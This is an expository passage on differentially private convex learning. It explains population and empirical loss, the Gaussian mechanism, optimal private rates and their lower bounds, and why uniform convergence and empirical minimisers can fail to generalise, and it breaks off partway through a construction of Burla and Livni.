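# Uniform stability and population loss bounds in differentially private convex learning

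## Private learning with a convex loss: the setting

Differentially private convex learning means fitting a model to sensitive records so that it does well on new data but reveals almost nothing about any single record. The model is a vector of numbers, the error is a convex function of that vector, and the algorithm protects the records by adding random noise somewhere in its computation. The subject combines statistical learning theory, which explains when a model fitted to a sample works beyond that sample, with differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy from 2006. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

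*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes the aim of differential privacy as learning about a population while learning nothing about an individual. Its example is a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. The finding may raise a smoker's insurance premium, but Dwork and Roth do not count this as a breach of privacy, because the finding would have been the same without that smoker's record.

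Ordinary model fitting gives no such assurance. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, point out that the median of a data set is typically one of the data points, so publishing it may reveal someone's record. The support vector machine, a standard classifier, exposes records less obviously, because its solution is often written in a form that contains a few exact training records.

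### The learning problem

A learner receives a sample $S = (z_1, \ldots, z_n)$ of $n$ independent records from an unknown distribution $P$ and uses it to choose a parameter vector $w$ from an allowed set $W \subset \mathbb{R}^d$. The set is closed and bounded. It is also convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Its radius $M$ is the length of the longest vector in it. A loss function $\ell(w, z)$ measures how badly $w$ does on the record $z$.

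Two averages of this loss matter. The population loss is the expected loss on a fresh record, and the empirical loss is the average over the sample:

$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[\ell(w, z)], \qquad \hat F_S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w, z_i).$$

The learner wants a small $F$ but can compute only $\hat F_S$. Since even the best vector in $W$ may have a substantial loss, the usual yardstick is the excess population loss, $F(w) - \min_{v \in W} F(v)$. The excess empirical loss is the same difference with $\hat F_S$ in place of $F$. (The 2014 paper by Bassily and colleagues uses the sum of the losses where most later work uses the average, so its bounds look $n$ times larger.)

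In logistic regression, for example, a record is a pair $z = (x, y)$, where $x$ is a vector of $d$ features and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is $\log(1 + \exp(-y\langle w, x\rangle))$. This loss is small when $\langle w, x \rangle$ has the same sign as the label and a large magnitude. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y\langle w, x\rangle)$, which is small under the same conditions.

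### What the loss has to satisfy

A function $f$ is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between any two of its points: $f(\alpha u + (1-\alpha)v) \le \alpha f(u) + (1-\alpha) f(v)$ for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, which makes the empirical loss practical to minimise. Both losses above are convex in $w$.

Convexity and a bounded $W$ are not enough for learning, even without a privacy requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove this in *Understanding Machine Learning* using one-dimensional regression with the squared loss $(wx - y)^2$, where $w$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. Suppose that all $n$ training records are copies of $(x, y) = (1, -1)$. If the learner outputs $w \ge -1/2$, then $P$ may consist of that record alone, and the learner's loss is at least $1/4$ where zero was possible. If the learner outputs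 $w < -1/2$, then $P$ may also contain the record $(1/\mu, 0)$ with a small probability $\mu$. The loss on that record is $(w/\mu)^2$, which contributes more than $1/(4\mu)$ to the population loss. For $n = 10{,}000$, their proof sets $\mu$ to about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. A sample then misses the rare record at least 99% of the time, and the population loss is more than about half a million, although $w = 0$ would have kept it below 1.

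The trouble is that one rare record can have an enormous loss. A Lipschitz condition rules this out. A loss is $L$-Lipschitz if, for every record $z$ and all $w, v \in W$,

$$|\ell(w, z) - \ell(v, z)| \le L\,\|w - v\|.$$

For a differentiable loss, the $L$-Lipschitz condition means that no gradient is longer than $L$. In classification, $L$ depends on the size of the features. The gradient of the logistic loss is $-yx/(1 + \exp(y\langle w, x\rangle))$, which is the feature vector times a number between $-1$ and $1$, so its length is at most $\|x\|$. The hinge loss has gradient $-yx$ on one side of its kink and zero on the other, which gives the same bound. Rescaling every feature vector to length at most 1 therefore gives $L = 1$ for both losses, for any dataset. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2011) builds this rescaling into its model.

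Two further properties concern curvature. A differentiable loss is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, $\|\nabla \ell(w,z) - \nabla \ell(v,z)\| \le \beta\|w - v\|$, which limits how sharply the loss can bend. The logistic loss is smooth with $\beta = \|x\|^2/4$. The hinge loss is not smooth in general, because its slope jumps where $y\langle w, x\rangle = 1$. (If both $M$ and $\|x\|$ are at most 1, though, the learner can reach that point only at the very edge of $W$, and the hinge loss is simply linear on the whole set.)

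Strong convexity is the opposite kind of condition and puts a floor under the curvature. A function $f$ is $\lambda$-strongly convex if it lies above each of its tangent planes by a quadratic margin:

$$f(v) \ge f(w) + \langle g, v - w\rangle + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|v - w\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the gradient at $w$, or the slope of any plane that touches the graph at $w$ and stays below it. If $u$ minimises such a function, then $f(w) - f(u) \ge \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w - u\|^2$, so a vector whose value is nearly minimal must lie close to the minimiser. Neither the logistic nor the hinge loss has this property, since each is flat in every direction perpendicular to $x$. The common remedy is to add the regulariser $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the empirical loss, which makes the sum $\lambda$-strongly convex. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David add $\lambda\|w\|^2$ without the half, so their $\lambda$ is half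 of the one used here, and their constants need converting.

### A running example

One example is logistic regression on $n = 10{,}000$ people with $d = 100$ features each, where the feature vectors have length at most 1 and $W$ is the unit ball. Here $L = M = 1$, and we set the privacy parameters to $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-8}$.

$L$ and $M$ can be set to 1 without loss of generality, because any problem takes this form when the parameter is measured in units of $M$ and the loss in units of $LM$. Multiplying the excess loss by $LM$ converts it back to the original units. The rescaling changes the strong convexity constant from $\lambda$ to $\lambda M/L$, which cannot exceed 1 if the loss itself is $L$-Lipschitz on a ball of radius $M$.

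In the example, a learner that ignores the data and outputs $w = 0$ is at most a distance $M$ from the best vector, so its excess population loss is at most $LM = 1$. Any bound of 1 or more is therefore useless.

### The privacy requirement

Two samples are neighbours if they have the same size and differ in exactly one record. A randomised algorithm $A$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours $S$ and $S'$ and every set $O$ of possible outputs,

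$$\Pr[A(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S') \in O] + \delta.$$

The probability is over the algorithm's randomness only. The condition covers all pairs of neighbouring samples, including samples that $P$ would almost never produce, so the privacy guarantee holds even if the records are not independent, although the guarantee on the population loss does require independence.

With $\varepsilon = 1$, replacing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e \approx 2.72$, plus $\delta$. The additive $\delta$ has to be tiny because an algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability $\delta$, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition even with $\varepsilon = 0$, yet exposes $n\delta$ people on average. That average would be one person per run if $\delta$ were $1/n$, and is one person per ten thousand runs with the example's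 values. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) gives $\varepsilon < 1$ and $\delta$ far below $1/n$ as typical settings, and its main algorithm accepts $\varepsilon \le 1$ and $\delta \le 1/n^2$, so the example uses the largest values allowed.

Many authors use a different notion of neighbour, in which one sample has one more record than the other. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes that notion as the most common one when $n$ is secret, and replacement as the standard when $n$ is public. The choice affects the constants. If every record contributes a vector of length at most $C$ to a sum, adding or removing a record moves the sum by at most $C$, while replacing one can move it by $2C$. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, and *Beyond Membership* (2025) accordingly states that an algorithm that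 is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private under addition and removal is $(2\varepsilon, (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\delta)$-private under replacement. At the example's values that would be $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-8}$, a noticeably weaker guarantee, although analysing a particular algorithm directly often gives a better bound. Replacement is the natural choice here because the theory of generalisation also compares samples of equal size.

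A deterministic algorithm whose output depends on its data cannot meet the definition with $\delta < 1$. If the exact minimiser of the empirical loss is $w$ on $S$ and a different point on the neighbouring sample $S'$, then the event "the output is $w$" has probability 1 on $S$ and 0 on $S'$. Regularisation brings the two minimisers closer but does not make them equal, so some noise is still needed.

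### Noise, and what may follow it

The basic tool is the Gaussian mechanism. Let $f(S)$ be a vector computed from the sample, and let its sensitivity $\Delta$ be the largest distance $\|f(S) - f(S')\|$ over all neighbours. The mechanism releases $f(S) + Z$, where the coordinates of $Z$ are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The lecture notes of Brown and Liu (2026), in *Privacy Basics II*, contain a short proof that

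$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough for $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy whenever $\varepsilon \le 1$ and $\delta \le 1/2$. (They write out the proof for a single number; the noise looks the same in every direction, so for vectors only the direction of the change matters.) In the running example $\sigma \approx 6.18\,\Delta$.

The older textbook formula has $1.25/\delta$ in the logarithm and gives $6.11\,\Delta$, but its standard statement covers only $\varepsilon$ strictly below 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derive the exact condition for every $\varepsilon \ge 0$. In terms of the ratio $r = \sigma/\Delta$, the noise per unit of sensitivity, it reads

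$$\Phi\big(\tfrac{1}{2r} - \varepsilon r\big) \le \delta + e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\big(-\tfrac{1}{2r} - \varepsilon r\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Solving it numerically for the example gives $\sigma \approx 5.10\,\Delta$. The closed formula therefore wastes about a fifth of the noise, which matters to a practitioner but not to the way the bounds grow with $n$ and $d$.

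The dimension $d$ matters because the noise vector has length about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Suppose the learner releases the average of $n = 10{,}000$ vectors of length at most 1. Replacing one vector moves the average by at most $2/n = 0.0002$, so $\sigma \approx 0.0012$ in each coordinate. With 100 coordinates, the noise has length about 0.012, and with ten thousand it would be ten times longer.

Post-processing also preserves differential privacy. If $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private, then so is $g(A(S))$ for any function $g$ that does not use the sample again, because the event $g(A(S)) \in O$ is the event $A(S) \in g^{-1}(O)$. If a learner's noisy vector lies outside $W$, the learner can therefore move it to the nearest point of $W$ without weakening the privacy guarantee.

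### Splitting the excess population loss

The task is to find an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private algorithm whose output has low expected excess population loss, given $n$ independent records, a convex $L$-Lipschitz loss and a bounded convex set $W$. This is usually called differentially private stochastic convex optimisation (DP-SCO). The version that considers only excess empirical loss is called differentially private empirical risk minimisation (DP-ERM). Researchers are still extending the task. *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails* and *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (both 2026) start from the same population loss over the same kind of set, and aim to replace the worst-case constant $L$ with something milder.

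DP-ERM is the older and better understood of the two problems, so it makes sense to ask how much of DP-SCO it already solves. Write $\hat w = A(S)$ for the output and $w^*$ for a minimiser of the population loss in $W$. Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives

$$F(\hat w) - F(w^*) = \underbrace{F(\hat w) - \hat F_S(\hat w)}_{\text{generalisation gap}} + \underbrace{\hat F_S(\hat w) - \min_{w \in W}\hat F_S(w)}_{\text{excess empirical loss}} + \underbrace{\min_{w \in W}\hat F_S(w) - F(w^*)}_{\text{leftover}}.$$

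The leftover does not depend on the algorithm, and in expectation it is never positive. The minimum of the empirical loss is at most its value at $w^*$. Since $w^*$ depends on $P$ and not on the sample, the average loss of $w^*$ over $n$ fresh records has expectation exactly $F(w^*)$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{w \in W}\hat F_S(w)\Big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\hat F_S(w^*)\big] = F(w^*).$$

Bassily and colleagues use this step in their 2019 analysis, and it leaves

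$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(\hat w) - F(w^*)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\text{generalisation gap}\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{excess empirical loss}\big],$$

with expectations over both the sample and the algorithm's randomness. On a particular unlucky sample the leftover can be positive, so a bound that holds with high probability needs an extra argument.

The terms are easy to see in a problem where there is nothing to learn. Let the records be uniformly random unit vectors in $\mathbb{R}^{100}$, let $\ell(w, z) = -\langle w, z\rangle$, and let $W$ be the unit ball, so that $L = M = 1$ as in the running example. Then $F(w) = 0$ for every $w$. The average of $n = 10{,}000$ such vectors has a length of about $1/\sqrt{n} = 0.01$, so a learner that minimises the empirical loss chooses the unit vector $w$ in the direction of that average and has an empirical loss of about $-0.01$. The gap is then $0.01$,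 the excess empirical loss is zero and the leftover is $-0.01$. A learner that always answers $w = 0$ has no gap but an excess empirical loss of $0.01$. In both cases the true excess population loss is zero and the inequality gives a bound of $0.01$, so dropping the leftover keeps the bound valid but can make it slightly loose.

The constant answer also shows why neither term is worth minimising alone. It is perfectly private and never overfits, but when there is something to learn, its excess empirical loss can be as large as 1. The work on DP-ERM gives private algorithms with small excess empirical loss, but leaves open how to bound the gap. For a vector chosen before seeing the data, the expected gap is zero, by the same reasoning that applied to $w^*$. That reasoning fails for the output of a learning algorithm, which depends on the records in $\hat F_S$. Intuitively, the gap should be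 small if no single record has much influence on the output. Uniform stability makes this idea exact, and differential privacy also limits the influence of single records.

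## The best achievable rate, and why uniform convergence misses it

A bound on the generalisation gap is good enough if it adds no more to the excess population loss than every private learner has to pay anyway. For convex $L$-Lipschitz losses on a set of radius $M$, the smallest expected excess population loss that an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private algorithm can guarantee for every distribution is, up to logarithmic factors,

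$$LM\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}\right).$$

Bassily and colleagues established this rate in 2019. For moderately smooth losses, their noisy gradient method has an expected excess of at most $10LM$ times the larger of the two terms, and a modified version achieves the same rate for non-smooth losses. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, Koren and Talwar, 2020) reached the same rate for smooth losses with about $n$ gradient computations, as many as the best non-private algorithms use.

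The first term comes from sampling and the second from privacy. In the running example, the sampling term is $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$ and the privacy term is $\sqrt{100 \times 18.4}/10{,}000 \approx 0.004$. The privacy term is larger only when $d$ exceeds $\varepsilon^2 n/\log(1/\delta)$, which is about 540 features here. With fewer features, privacy does not change the order of magnitude of the loss. DP-ERM has no such range of $d$, because a non-private algorithm can bring the excess empirical loss down to zero, while the lowest excess empirical loss a private algorithm can achieve grows with $\sqrt d$ at every sample size.

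These figures leave out the constants. With its factor of 10 included, the 2019 theorem guarantees only 0.1 in the example. In the comparisons below, constants are 1 unless stated otherwise.

### Why no private learner can do better

The sampling term applies to all learners, private or not, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let $w$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, let each record $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the loss be $-wz$. Suppose the mean of $z$ is either $0.005$ or $-0.005$. The best $w$ is then $1$ or $-1$, and choosing the wrong end raises the expected loss by $0.01$. With 10,000 records, the sample average has a standard deviation of about $0.01$, which equals the distance between the two candidate means. The best rule, choosing the sign of the sample average, picks the wrong end about 31% of the time. So every learner has an expected excess loss of at least about $0.003$ under one of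 the two distributions. For general $n$, the same calculation with means $\pm 1/(2\sqrt n)$ gives about $0.3/\sqrt n$. The 2014 paper by Bassily and colleagues points to a central limit argument of this kind for linear losses.

The privacy term comes from the lower bounds for DP-ERM in that 2014 paper. Its records are vectors of length 1 whose $d$ entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt d$, its loss is $-\langle w, z\rangle$, and $W$ is the unit ball. Write $\bar z$ for the average of the records and $u$ for the unit vector in its direction. Then $u$ minimises the empirical loss, and the excess empirical loss of any $w$ in the ball is

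$$\|\bar z\|\,(1 - \langle w, u\rangle) \ge \tfrac12 \|\bar z\|\,\|w - u\|^2.$$

A learner with small excess loss therefore estimates the direction of $\bar z$ well, and privacy limits how accurate this estimate can be.

For pure privacy, a counting argument gives the limit. There are $2^{d/2}$ of these vectors with every two of them at least $1/8$ apart. For each one, form a data set of $n$ copies of it. Suppose that a pure $\varepsilon$-private algorithm estimates the average to within $1/16$ with probability at least $1/2$ on every one of these data sets. Any two of the data sets differ in all $n$ records, and replacing the records one at a time changes a probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon n}$. So when the algorithm runs on the first data set, its output must land near each of the $2^{d/2}$ vectors with probability at least $\frac12 e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The neighbourhoods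 do not overlap, so the probabilities add up to at most 1:

$$2^{d/2}\cdot \tfrac12 e^{-\varepsilon n} \le 1.$$

This forces $n$ to be at least of order $d/\varepsilon$. With fewer records, the algorithm must fail on one of the data sets.

To cover larger samples, Bassily and colleagues take about $d/(20\varepsilon)$ hard records and fill the rest of the data set with equal numbers of a fixed vector and its negative. These extra records cancel in the sum, and the algorithm could have added them itself, so they don't make the problem easier. They do shrink the average to a length of about $d/(20\varepsilon n)$, and an output that points in the wrong direction then has excess loss of order $d/(\varepsilon n)$.

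The counting argument fails for $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-privacy because the additive $\delta$ accumulates over the $n$ replacements. The 2014 paper instead uses fingerprinting codes, which are data sets built so that any accurate estimate of their average contains detectable traces of individual records. The critical sample size falls from $d/\varepsilon$ to $\sqrt d/\varepsilon$, and the same filling gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$ when $\delta$ is well below $1/n$.

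### From a population learner to an empirical minimiser

These lower bounds concern the excess empirical loss on a worst-case data set. A population learner only has to do well on random samples, so it might conceivably escape them. The 2019 paper by Bassily and colleagues rules this out with a reduction. Suppose that $A$ is a private learner whose expected excess population loss is at most $a$ for every distribution. They use it to build a private algorithm $B$ whose expected excess empirical loss is at most $a$ on every data set. Given a data set $S$ of $n$ records, $B$ works as follows:

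1. Let $P_S$ be the distribution that picks one of the $n$ records of $S$ uniformly at random.
2. Draw $n$ records independently from $P_S$, with replacement, to form a new sample $T$.
3. Run $A$ on $T$ and return its output.

The population loss of $w$ under $P_S$ is the average of $\ell(w, z_i)$ over the records of $S$, which is the empirical loss $\hat F_S(w)$. The excess population loss of $A$ under $P_S$ is therefore the excess empirical loss of $B$ on $S$. Since $A$ receives an independent sample from $P_S$, its accuracy guarantee bounds both.

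Privacy takes more care, because step 2 can draw the same record several times. Let $S$ and $S'$ differ in record $k$, and run step 2 on both with the same random indices. The resulting samples $T$ and $T'$ differ in $r$ places, where $r$ is the number of times that the index $k$ came up. Its mean is 1, and a standard tail bound shows that $r$ exceeds $R = 4\log(2/\delta)$ with probability at most $\delta/2$. If $A$ is $(\varepsilon', \delta')$-private, then changing $r \le R$ records changes the probability of an event by a factor of at most $e^{R\varepsilon'}$ plus at most $R e^{R\varepsilon'}\delta'$. Setting

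$$\varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon}{4\log(2/\delta)}, \qquad \delta' = \frac{e^{-\varepsilon}\,\delta}{8\log(2/\delta)}$$

makes the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ and the additive part $\delta/2$. Together with the $\delta/2$ for unusually large $r$, this shows that $B$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private.

The DP-ERM lower bound now applies to $B$, so $a$ must be at least of order $LM\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$. The reduction loses a logarithmic factor because $A$ must be more private than $B$. For $B$ to have the example's $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-8}$, $A$ needs $\varepsilon' \approx 0.013$, which makes the lower bound for $A$ about 76 times smaller than $LM\sqrt d/(\varepsilon' n)$. Much of this factor of 76 comes from the tail bound. An exact calculation shows that $r$ exceeds 11 with probability below $\delta/2$, so a factor of 11 would suffice.

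The lower bound also lacks the $\log(1/\delta)$ that appears under the root in the upper bound. Su, Hu and Wang (2021), in *Faster Rates of Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove population lower bounds that include this factor. They apply when $F$ rises at least as fast as some power $\theta \ge 2$ of the distance from its minimiser, and have the form $(\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}/(\varepsilon n))^{\theta/(\theta-1)}$.

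### Pure privacy and strong convexity

Under pure privacy, the factor $\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}$ in the privacy term becomes $d$, consistent with the counting argument. Su and colleagues report an upper bound of $10LM(1/\sqrt n + d/(\varepsilon n))$ for an algorithm from the 2020 paper by Feldman, Koren and Talwar, where $M$ bounds the distance from the starting point to the best vector. In the example, the privacy term rises from about 0.004 to 0.01. With fewer than about 18 features, $d$ is smaller than $\log(1/\delta)$, and the pure algorithm has both a better bound and a stronger privacy guarantee. *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* gives a nearly matching lower bound that holds with high probability, and the rate in that paper approaches the one above as its assumption on the gradients approaches a Lipschitz condition.

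If every loss is also $\lambda$-strongly convex, the rates improve to roughly their squares. The 2014 lower bound shows why. With the loss $\frac12\|w - z\|^2$, the excess empirical loss is exactly $\frac12\|w - \bar z\|^2$, which is proportional to the square of the error in estimating the average. The table lists the terms for each case and their values in the example's units, with $\lambda$ set to 1, its largest possible value.

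| Loss | Sampling | $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-privacy adds | Pure privacy adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | $\frac{LM}{\sqrt n}$ = 0.01 | $\frac{LM\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}$ ≈ 0.004 | $\frac{LMd}{\varepsilon n}$ = 0.01 |
| $\lambda$-strongly convex | $\frac{L^2}{\lambda n}$ = 0.0001 | $\frac{L^2 d\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda\varepsilon^2n^2}$ ≈ 0.00002 | $\frac{L^2d^2}{\lambda\varepsilon^2n^2}$ = 0.0001 |

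The strongly convex rates are tight only when $\lambda M/L$ is not small. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the sampling term is back to 0.01, so a smaller $\lambda$ gives no improvement over the convex rate. The upper row applies to the running example because the logistic loss is not strongly convex.

All of these rates are worst cases over distributions. Su and colleagues reduce the sampling term from $1/n$ to $1/n^{\tau}$ for any fixed $\tau > 1$, if $n$ is large enough, the loss is nonnegative, and the population loss is strongly convex with a minimum value close to zero.

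### Bounding the gap at every point at once

DP-ERM algorithms already achieve an excess empirical loss of the same order as the privacy term. They would therefore solve DP-SCO if their generalisation gap were of order $LM/\sqrt n$. The classical way to bound the gap ignores the algorithm. Uniform convergence means that, with high probability over the sample, the empirical loss is close to the population loss on all of $W$ simultaneously:

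$$\sup_{w \in W} |F(w) - \hat F_S(w)| \le a.$$

Every algorithm outputs some point of $W$, so its gap is then at most $a$, however it uses the data.

The standard proof covers $W$ with a fine grid. About $(LM/a)^d$ grid points are enough to put one within a distance of order $a/L$ of every $w$, and the Lipschitz condition carries a bound from the grid to the points in between. At a single grid point, the empirical loss is an average over $n$ independent records, and it misses its mean by $a$ with a probability of at most about $e^{-c\,n a^2/(LM)^2}$ for some constant $c$. Multiplying this probability by the number of grid points gives something small once $n$ exceeds $d\,(LM/a)^2$ by a logarithmic factor. Solved for $a$, the bound is

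$$a \approx LM\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

In the example this is 0.1, ten times the sampling term and more than twenty times the privacy term.

The argument never uses convexity, so one might hope that convexity improves the result. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that in the worst case it does not. His construction starts from a collection $U$ of at least $2^{d/6}$ unit vectors in which any two have an inner product of at most $1/2$. A record is a random subset $V$ of $U$ that includes each vector independently with probability $1/2$, and the loss is

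$$\ell(w, V) = \max\Big\{\tfrac12,\ \max_{u \in V}\langle u, w\rangle\Big\}.$$

A maximum of convex 1-Lipschitz functions is convex and 1-Lipschitz, so the loss satisfies all the assumptions. At a vector $u$ in the collection, the loss is 1 if the record contains $u$ and $1/2$ if it does not. So $F(u) = 3/4$, while the origin achieves the minimum of $1/2$.

In a sample of $n \le d/6$ records, a given candidate vector $u$ is missing from every record with probability $2^{-n}$. There are at least $2^{d/6}$ candidates, so with probability above $1/2$ at least one is missing from every record. At that vector, every training loss is $1/2$, the lowest possible value, so it exactly minimises the empirical loss, but its excess population loss is $1/4$.

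With more records, no vector is likely to be missing, but some vectors still appear in clearly fewer than half of the records. Counting these gives Feldman's general lower bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for uniform convergence. The constant in this bound is small. In the example, with 100 dimensions and 10,000 records, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.1, but the construction forces a gap of only about 0.011 at the most underrepresented vector, so the 0.1 shows only how the bound scales.

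The scaling matters most in high dimensions. If the example had $d = 10{,}000$ features instead of 100, $\sqrt{d/n}$ would be 1, which is no better than ignoring the data, while the optimal private rate would be only about $0.01 + 0.043$.

Feldman also showed that milder losses don't avoid the problem. A smooth version of the construction still has a minimiser with an excess of $1/128$ when $n \le d/6$. The failure also persists in a version based on error-correcting codes, which uses only $d/2$ different losses, each computable in time proportional to $d$. Adding a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, a common regulariser, doesn't prevent it either. Without the Lipschitz condition, empirical minimisation can fail at every sample size even in two dimensions, for convex losses with values between 0 and 1.

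### The exception for generalised linear models

Feldman's example does not cover many losses used in practice. In a generalised linear model, the loss depends on the parameter only through one inner product, so $\ell(w, z) = g(\langle w, x\rangle; y)$ for some function $g$. Logistic regression and support vector machines have this form. Feldman's loss does not, because the loss on each record depends on exponentially many directions.

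For these models, uniform convergence costs no factor of $\sqrt d$. Let $g$ be $L_g$-Lipschitz in its first argument and let the feature vectors have length at most $R$, so that $L = L_gR$. A standard argument compares the gap with how well the losses can correlate with independent random signs $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, and then removes $g$ at the price of its Lipschitz constant:

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{w\in W}\big(F(w) - \hat F_S(w)\big) \le 2L_g\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{\|w\|\le M}\Big\langle w, \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_ix_i\Big\rangle = 2L_gM\,\mathbb{E}\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_ix_i\Big\| \le \frac{2LM}{\sqrt n}.$$

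The last step holds because the random signs cancel the cross terms, so the expected squared length of the sum is at most $nR^2$ in any dimension.

The running example is a logistic regression, so its gap is at most 0.02 in expectation for any algorithm, private or not. The general argument gives 0.1 because it assumes only that the loss is convex and Lipschitz. In 2014, Bassily and colleagues used the generalised linear structure to obtain a population loss bound of order $LM/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms, for private models of this kind when $n$ is well above $d/\varepsilon^2$. The difficulty remains for losses without this structure.

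### What exact minimisers can and cannot do

Uniform convergence asks for more than learning needs, because it covers points that no sensible algorithm would choose. For empirical minimisers alone, Feldman could prove only that the excess population loss can be of order $d/n$, much less than $\sqrt{d/n}$ when $d$ is well below $n$. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that this is essentially the truth. With $L = M = 1$ and losses between $-1$ and $1$, they prove that if

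$$n \ge \frac{3d\ln(40/\alpha)}{\alpha} + \frac{40}{\alpha^2},$$

then with probability at least $3/4$, every $w$ whose empirical loss is within $\alpha$ of that of $w^*$ has an excess population loss of at most $40\alpha$. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess of any empirical minimiser is thus at most $d/n + 1/\sqrt n$.

Convexity is what replaces $\sqrt{d/n}$ by $d/n$. Consider how far the loss at $w$ lies above its tangent plane at $w^*$:

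$$D_z(w) = \ell(w, z) - \ell(w^*, z) - \langle\nabla\ell(w^*, z), w - w^*\rangle.$$

$D_z(w)$ is never negative, because a convex function lies above its tangent planes. If $w^*$ is in the interior of $W$, the gradients at $w^*$ average to zero over the population, so the mean of $D_z(w)$ is exactly the excess population loss of $w$. For a bad $w$, this mean is at least $2\alpha$. Because $D_z(w)$ is also bounded and non-negative, its sample average falls below $\alpha$ with probability only about $e^{-c\alpha n}$. Carmon and colleagues compare this to telling coins apart. About $1/\alpha$ tosses can distinguish a coin that shows heads with probability $\alpha$ from one with probability $2\alpha$, but distinguishing $\frac12 - \alpha$ from $\frac12 + \alpha$ takes about $1/\alpha^2$. The tangent term needs no grid, because the sample's average gradient at $w^*$ has length about $1/\sqrt n$.

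Because the theorem allows an error of $\alpha$, it also covers private algorithms that only approximately minimise the empirical loss. So for $d$ up to about $\sqrt n$, any DP-ERM algorithm with the optimal excess empirical loss also has the optimal population rate, up to logarithmic factors. The running example is exactly at this limit, with $d = \sqrt n = 100$, but the constants are too large for the theorem to apply there. With 100 features, the bound drops below the trivial value of 1 only at about 150,000 records. When $d$ is of order $n$, the term $d/n$ is constant and the bound is vacuous at any sample size.

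Feldman's construction has bad minimisers when $d$ is large, but the origin is also a minimiser and is a good one, so a better tie-breaking rule might be enough. An older construction with a unique bad minimiser needed a dimension exponential in $n$, and Feldman left open whether a dimension linear in $n$ would suffice. Burla and Livni (2026) proved that it does in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. For every $n$, they construct a convex 1-Lipschitz problem in dimension $d = 6n$ where, with probability at least $1/2$, the empirical minimiser is unique and has excess population loss above a fixed constant. In that event, every vector whose excess empirical loss is below a threshold of order $n^{-3/2}$ also has excess population loss above that constant.

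The obvious attempt would be to add random linear terms to Feldman's loss so that the origin stops being a minimiser. That fails because the bad vector depends on the sample, and random linear terms chosen in advance cannot favour the right bad vector for every sample. Burla and Livni instead make the minimiser encode the sample. In a simplified version with $d$ of order $n^2$, a record is an index $i$ and the parameter has two parts, a message $w_{\text{msg}}$ and a code $w_{\text{code}}$. The loss on record $i$ combines three main ingredients:

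- A reward $-\langle w_{\text{msg}}, e_i\rangle$, where $e_i$ is the $i$-th unit vector. Averaged over the sample, it pulls the message towards the vector $v_S$ that marks which indices the sample contains.
- A version of Feldman's loss on $w_{\text{code}}$. For each sample $S$ there is a unit vector $c_S$, taken from an error-correcting code, that looks harmless on all sampled indices and is costly on all others.
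- A link between the two parts, $\max\{0, p(w)\}$, with

$$p(w) = \max_{S'}\Big\{\frac{1}{2n}\langle v_{S'}, w_{\text{msg}}\rangle - \kappa\,\langle c_{S'}, w_{\text{code}}\rangle\Big\},$$

where $S'$ runs over all possible samples without repeated indices and $\kappa$ is a very small positive number.

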